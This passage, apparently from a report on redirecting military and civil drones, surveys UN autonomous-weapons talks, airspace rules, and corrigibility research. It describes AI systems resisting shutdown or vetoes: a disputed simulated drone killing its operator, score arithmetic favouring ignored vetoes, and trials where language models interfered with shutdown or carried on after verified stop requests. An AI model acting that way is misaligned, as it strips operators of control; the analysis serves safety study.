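British and American policy both allow the human judgement to come before the weapon chooses its target. Neither expressly requires a person to approve every attack after a change of task. The American directive gives officials more detailed procedures. The British wording makes the effect of a diversion clearer, because a person's involvement can hardly be appropriate to the context if the context has changed since. Britain is also bound by Additional Protocol I to cancel or suspend an attack when the facts require it.

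### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

An expert group finished three years of work in early September 2026 by agreeing on elements for a possible instrument. Its chair summarised them a few days later at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. This requirement is directly relevant to diversions because a new task may put the weapon in circumstances nobody has assessed.

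According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the text, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Even so, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, supported negotiating a binding treaty.

Russia blocked formal negotiations in November despite that majority (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), and the parties agreed to keep talking until 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the compromise as two years to suggest rules that could be binding or optional. At the end of 2026, the talks have produced no new legal duty for a crew or commander who changes a drone's task.

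### A treaty, existing law or national policy

Supporters of a treaty want one standard of human control for every country that joins. Austria argued at the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), considers the matter urgent because armies already use autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. A treaty could settle the case of the scattering tanks by specifying how narrow an operator's selection must be and how long it lasts.

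A rule against drones choosing their own targets would be hard to enforce. A drone that attacks only targets chosen by people could be choosing its own a day later after a software change, so an inspector could learn little from the aircraft itself. Records of each attack would be better evidence, but few armed forces would want to share them.

Russia's delegate told the United Nations meeting that existing law already applies in full, that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack supports the first claim, since it applies however late the facts change. But existing law contains no test of how recent a human judgement must be when software picks the target. Two governments could accept every duty in the protocol and still disagree about whether an approval was still valid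 after the tanks scattered.

National policy can answer such questions in more detail, and officials can revise it every year as the technology changes, but they can also weaken it without anyone else's consent. Liang reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon later took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract limits on fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can't set their own limits, more depends on the directive and on the law.

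A government can combine these approaches. No treaty is likely from this convention before 2028, so national rules offer the quickest improvement. One useful rule would be that every permission to attack names the target, the area and an expiry time, and lapses when the aircraft gets a new task. Crews would sometimes lose a target while waiting for renewal, so commanders might waive the automatic lapse, but not the duty to look again, when troops are under fire.

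### Permission to use the air

Civil aviation rules already combine an advance plan with changes made in flight. In the United States, a pilot flying on instruments in controlled airspace must file a flight plan and receive a clearance from air traffic control. A controller can change the route at any time to keep aircraft apart. The pilot must follow the clearance unless the controller amends it, an emergency arises or a collision warning requires a manoeuvre.

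A drone operator may also need a separate authorisation to fly, which typically limits the flight to a certain area and set of altitudes. If the drone watching the coastal road is authorised only for the coast and the emergency office asks it to search the hills, the operator has to get the authorisation amended. A controller may be able to guide the drone safely through the traffic, but that clearance doesn't extend the authorisation. The Federal Aviation Administration has a faster amendment process for emergencies such as search and rescue.

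Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, military and other state aircraft need a country's authorisation to fly over its territory, so a controller's agreement is not enough to cross a border. A crew is unlikely to get this authorisation in the middle of a search, so operators who expect such diversions should arrange it before take-off. For domestic flights, they can apply for a larger area than the planned route needs, so that they are already authorised to fly over nearby hills, for example, if someone goes missing there.

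## Could a learning system resist a changed order?

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that attacked its operator. The drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a person had to approve each attack. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes Hamilton as saying the operator sometimes refused, but the system "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. He said that after being trained not to kill the operator, the system destroyed the communication tower the operator used (PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*).

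Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told reporters that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, added a correction to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton agreed that nobody in the Air Force had run the experiment, but still called the outcome plausible.

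The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. Its reasoning is still worth testing, because many learning systems are trained on a score, and a person who cancels tasks can lower it.

### The veto in numbers

Suppose a drone's software learns by trial and error to raise its average score, a method called reinforcement learning. A completed task earns 10 points and a vetoed task earns nothing. The operator vetoes 30 per cent of tasks. The software also has some way to ignore vetoes, which takes 1 point off its score for each task.

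- Obey vetoes: 0.7 × 10 = 7 points
- Ignore vetoes: 10 − 1 = 9 points

Training that only raises the score will favour ignoring the operator, even if the software has no hostility or survival instinct. The software loses an average of 3 points per task if it obeys vetoes and 1 point if it ignores them. If the operator vetoed fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, obeying would score higher.

The designers could add a penalty. If they deduct 5 points for the one method of ignoring vetoes that they know about, that method scores only 4, but a method they haven't thought of still scores 9. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to penalties in general because a penalty gives the system a reason to search for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. Attacking the communication tower in Hamilton's story is an example of such a method.

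The designers could instead reward the software for each veto it obeys. At 10 points per obeyed veto, obeying scores 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, which beats 9. Any reward above about 6.7 points makes obeying the better choice, but only a reward of exactly 10 makes the software's score independent of how often the operator vetoes. At 8 points, the software still loses 2 points per veto, so it would gain by making vetoes rarer if doing so used fewer points than it saved. At 15 points, a veto is worth 5 more than a completed task, so the software gains by proposing targets that the operator is sure to reject.

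Soares and colleagues prove the same pattern for a shutdown button. If the payoff for shutting down is too low, the system gains by preventing the button press, and if it is too high, the system gains by causing one. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that the second problem is less serious than it looks, and defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down. Such a goal may suit a system whose owners would switch it off at the first sign of trouble, but it doesn't suit a drone that has to stay useful for 20 hours.

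A fixed reward for obeying also goes out of date when the task changes. If the crew diverts the drone to a task worth 20 points and the reward stays at 10, obeying the order scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, and ignoring it scores 19.

### Paying exactly enough

Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term corrigibility for the property the designers want here. A corrigible system doesn't resist when its operators correct, redirect or stop it. In their definition, it also doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the fault, and stays correctable as it changes or builds new systems.

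One candidate solution, utility indifference, recalculates the payment for every action. Let U_N be the system's normal score, U_S a score that rewards shutting down safely, and a the action it takes before anyone decides whether to press the button. Its total score is:

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if someone does

The correction f(a) is the normal score the system would expect after action a without a press, minus the shutdown score it would expect after a with one:

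f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The two cases then have the same expected score whatever the system does first. The proof assumes that the system maximises its expected score and that designers can define a safe shutdown. Defining one is hard because, for example, an aircraft can't simply cut its engine. Under these assumptions, the system shuts down when someone presses the button, and beforehand it won't give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

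Soares and colleagues found two faults in their own proposed design. One is that, until someone presses the shutdown button, the system acts exactly as if nobody ever will, so it gives up nothing to keep the button working. A drone with this design would fly behind a ridge that blocks its radio link if that saved a minute, even though its operators could not send it a veto there.

The other fault is that the system can raise its expected score by causing its own button to be pressed. Suppose the normal score is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But if it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives an expected score of 10. Drone software with this score might trigger its own recall whenever a search was going badly.

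In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all their requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends their shutdown-resistance results to cover simple reward maximisers that have to act on incomplete information.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

A system that learns during its missions raises a further problem, because it also learns from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries the robot inside. The average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners never meant to discourage it from going out.

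A system is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the learning method values each step. Q-learning, a common method, uses the best action the system could take next, while Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action the system actually takes next, even if the operator forces it.

In the veto example, suppose a veto makes the drone hold fire. Q-learning assigns obedience a value of 10, because attacking is the best next action and earns 10 whenever the operator allows it. Ignoring vetoes is worth 9, so the software learns to obey them. Sarsa averages in the forced holds, which lowers the value of obedience to 7, so it learns to ignore vetoes. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. The result depends on the veto replacing the drone's action. If the drone attacked and the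 operator then withheld the points, Q-learning would learn the lower value too.

Their main proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from the others, and a system that keeps trying every action in every situation forever. Interruptions must also leave the system enough opportunity to do this. No aircraft meets these conditions, partly because a drone can't keep trying actions that make it crash.

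The larger objection, raised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), is that the guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all methods can be made safe this way, and mention policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) partly answers the question by proving that methods which judge a whole policy only by its total reward leave a system with an incentive to avoid having its actions changed. Q-learning ignores any such change, which matters for drones with runtime assurance because a monitor that overrides commands also changes the system's actions. But a system that ignores changes to its actions also won't learn to avoid damaging its own controls.

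### Treating a veto as information

Both of these answers are meant to make the system indifferent to the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives it an incentive to accept the veto. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise what a person values but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

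Suppose a drone's software estimates a 70 per cent chance that a task is worth 10 points to the operator and a 30 per cent chance that it does 10 points of harm, and the operator knows which is true.

- Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points
- Switch off: 0 points
- Propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points

Waiting is best here because a veto prevents harm that the software's own score counts, whereas in the earlier example a veto took away points. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of the expected good that the software would lose by switching off (7 here) and the expected harm it would risk by acting (3). With a perfectly rational operator, this advantage is never negative.

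Real operators make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, and acting at once becomes better when e exceeds 30 per cent. If the software is 99 per cent sure that the task is good, an error rate of just over 1 per cent is enough to make acting at once better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. The drone crew in Uruzgan made serious mistakes, and software trained on records of such mistakes might learn to trust operators less.

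Designers can't solve this by making the software as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

The main objection, made by Carey (2017) in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is that the incentive to obey disappears if the programmers make a mistake in the set of values that the system considers possible. Suppose they allow for the drone following the wrong vehicle but forget that children might be standing beside the right one. Once the software is sure it has the right vehicle, a veto gives it no new information, so it treats the veto as an operator's error and overrides it, in the very case the programmers failed to foresee. Carey argues for designs that need less of the system to be correct, such as only one small module that engineers have verified.

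### From stopping to redirecting

Unlike a shutdown, which only ends the old objective, dynamic tasking replaces it with a new one that the software may score higher or lower. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states that a system with a switch between two goals should preserve the switch and neither prevent nor cause its use.

Suppose software earns 10 points an hour for watching a road and 4 for searching hills for a missing walker. If its training counts points over the whole flight, it scores higher by continuing to watch the road. If searching earns 15 instead, it scores higher by getting someone to order a search, and it might report every pale rock as a possible person. Reaper crews often receive new tasks because of something they reported, so software that writes the reports can influence its own orders without vetoing one or interfering with the radio.

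The indifference formula also applies to a changed order. With two hours left, the software forecasts 20 points for staying on the road. If it forecasts 8 for the search, the designers add 12 when the order changes, and if it forecasts 30, they subtract 10. Either way the total is 20, so the software gains nothing by preventing or inviting the change. This works only if the forecasts are accurate and the software can't inflate the one for the road.

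The faults carry over as well. Software that plans as if no new order will come has no reason to stay in radio range, save fuel for a diversion, or look after a camera that only the next task needs. These precautions should be constraints, set and checked outside the score. Orseau and Armstrong left open the similar problem of how to make a system that knows when it will be interrupted prepare its work for the interruption without resisting it. They thought this might need a completely different solution. A drone due to leave a convoy at three o'clock, for example, should warn the convoy and hand over what it has seen.

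The off-switch game extends more naturally to changed orders, because a new order is also evidence of what the commander values. But the software has to allow for priorities that change. If it treats "search the hills" only as a correction, it may infer that watching the road was always a mistake.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies systems that learn new values while still acting on their old ones. The old values can affect how readily such a system learns, and can give it a reason to manipulate the process. Armstrong finds a full solution for systems that hold a probability distribution over possible goals, but notes that nobody at the time knew how to build a general system of that kind.

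### Which drones could have this problem?

Most drone software isn't designed in a way that rewards resisting a changed order. A route planner takes the current task as an input, scores possible routes for it, and returns the best. When the crew enters a new task, the planner scores routes for that one and no longer uses the old scores. The calculation doesn't include future orders, so a route can't score higher by preventing one. The Reaper's autopilot, which holds a heading or follows stored points, is even less like the system in the veto example.

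A planner can lose this protection if its designers add a model of the operator. Some planning software already models the operator's likely choices so that the drone can stay out of restricted zones. If designers scored a similar planner on completed tasks, it could favour places where it predicted that operators would cancel fewer of them.

A policy trained on one reward has that objective built into its behaviour. If engineers train a network only to destroy missile sites, an order to search for survivors is an unfamiliar input. They can reduce the problem by making the order an input from the start, changing it at random times during training, and scoring each moment by the order then in force. The policy then gets no reward for continuing an old task, though it may still get more reward by steering its operators towards easy ones.

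A learning system has an incentive to resist a changed order only if four conditions hold. It must count points earned after the order changes, interruptions must lower its total, some available action must make interruptions less likely, and that action must lose fewer points than it saves. Hamilton's drone met all four conditions because the people telling the story included them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theory often leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. A system could likewise favour finishing its task in general but favour stopping once someone has asked it to. Thorstad is criticising the argument that AI could cause a global catastrophe because nobody could shut it down, and he thinks that argument needs much more support. Applied to drones, his point implies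 that a high score for the old task doesn't determine how a system will respond to a new order, so its designers have to train and test that response.

Thorstad also warns that some remedies make a system worse at its task. In one, researchers train a system to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In his example, a simulated agent could collect more coins by making its run longer, but it chooses between the short and long runs at random, however many coins the long one offers. A drone trained this way might go home early half the time, even when staying out would have found the walker.

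### What trained systems do when told to stop

Language models that carry out long tasks on computers are the best-studied case. They are relevant to drones because engineers have begun to use such models to turn requests into flight plans, although none of the experiments below involved an aircraft. The models may also have a general tendency to continue with a task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) observes that developers need persistence for any long task, but that a system is too persistent if it treats a changed instruction as one more obstacle.

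*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The models worked through simple problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. Some sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when not told to allow the shutdown. Explicitly telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

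The instruction worked less well in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than in the user's message. This is a bad sign for any design that relies on a written standing rule to make a drone's language model accept new orders.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines the same test. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and that the resistance vanished when the prompt said that shutdown took priority. This makes a survival drive an unlikely explanation, at least for that model. The finding is less reassuring for a drone crew, since an aircraft that carries on with a cancelled task is dangerous whatever the reason. But it suggests that a simple first step is to state in every tasking message that the new order replaces the old one.

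In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test, which inserted requests to stop at different points in records of software work and measured how seven models responded. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.1 per cent on all three sets.

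Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. The models often gave unfinished work as the reason, and Kimi K3 once postponed a confirmed shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

One of the six requests resembles a diversion, because it cited an emergency elsewhere that needed the resources and took precedence over the model's current task. On the command-line tasks, 6.1 per cent of responses to this request failed to comply, well above the average, and in most of those the model questioned whether the request was genuine. A plain notice that the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures on all three sets. None of the requests gave the model a new task, so the study can't show whether a model would take one up properly or drift back to the old one.

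Without the signature check, Fable 5's failures on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23 per cent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also planted fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes and Grok 4.6 for 15, but Fable 5 stopped for only one and Qwen for none. A drone needs to obey real orders and ignore fake ones, because an enemy could end its mission with a convincing false recall. These figures support signing every order. Signatures helped most models a great deal, but they don't guarantee that a model will obey.

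Rates of around 1 per cent would be far too high for a call to abort an attack. It is also unclear whether they will rise or fall as models improve. *The Veto Variable* describes a disagreement on this. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that rewarding deference in training could make it stable, so that small errors correct themselves, while others fear that training will produce systems that protect their goals. No result so far has settled this.

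Drone designers can guard against a model resisting a changed order before anyone knows whether it could, because a refusal has no effect until other software acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that whether anyone can halt an AI agent depends partly on what the surrounding program may do and who controls its permissions. On a drone, ordinary flight software could delete the old task as soon as a signed order arrived, put the aircraft in a holding pattern, and accept only plans for the new task. The model could still produce a bad plan or a slanted report, so a conventional planner could generate a second route for comparison, and the crew could check the report against the video.
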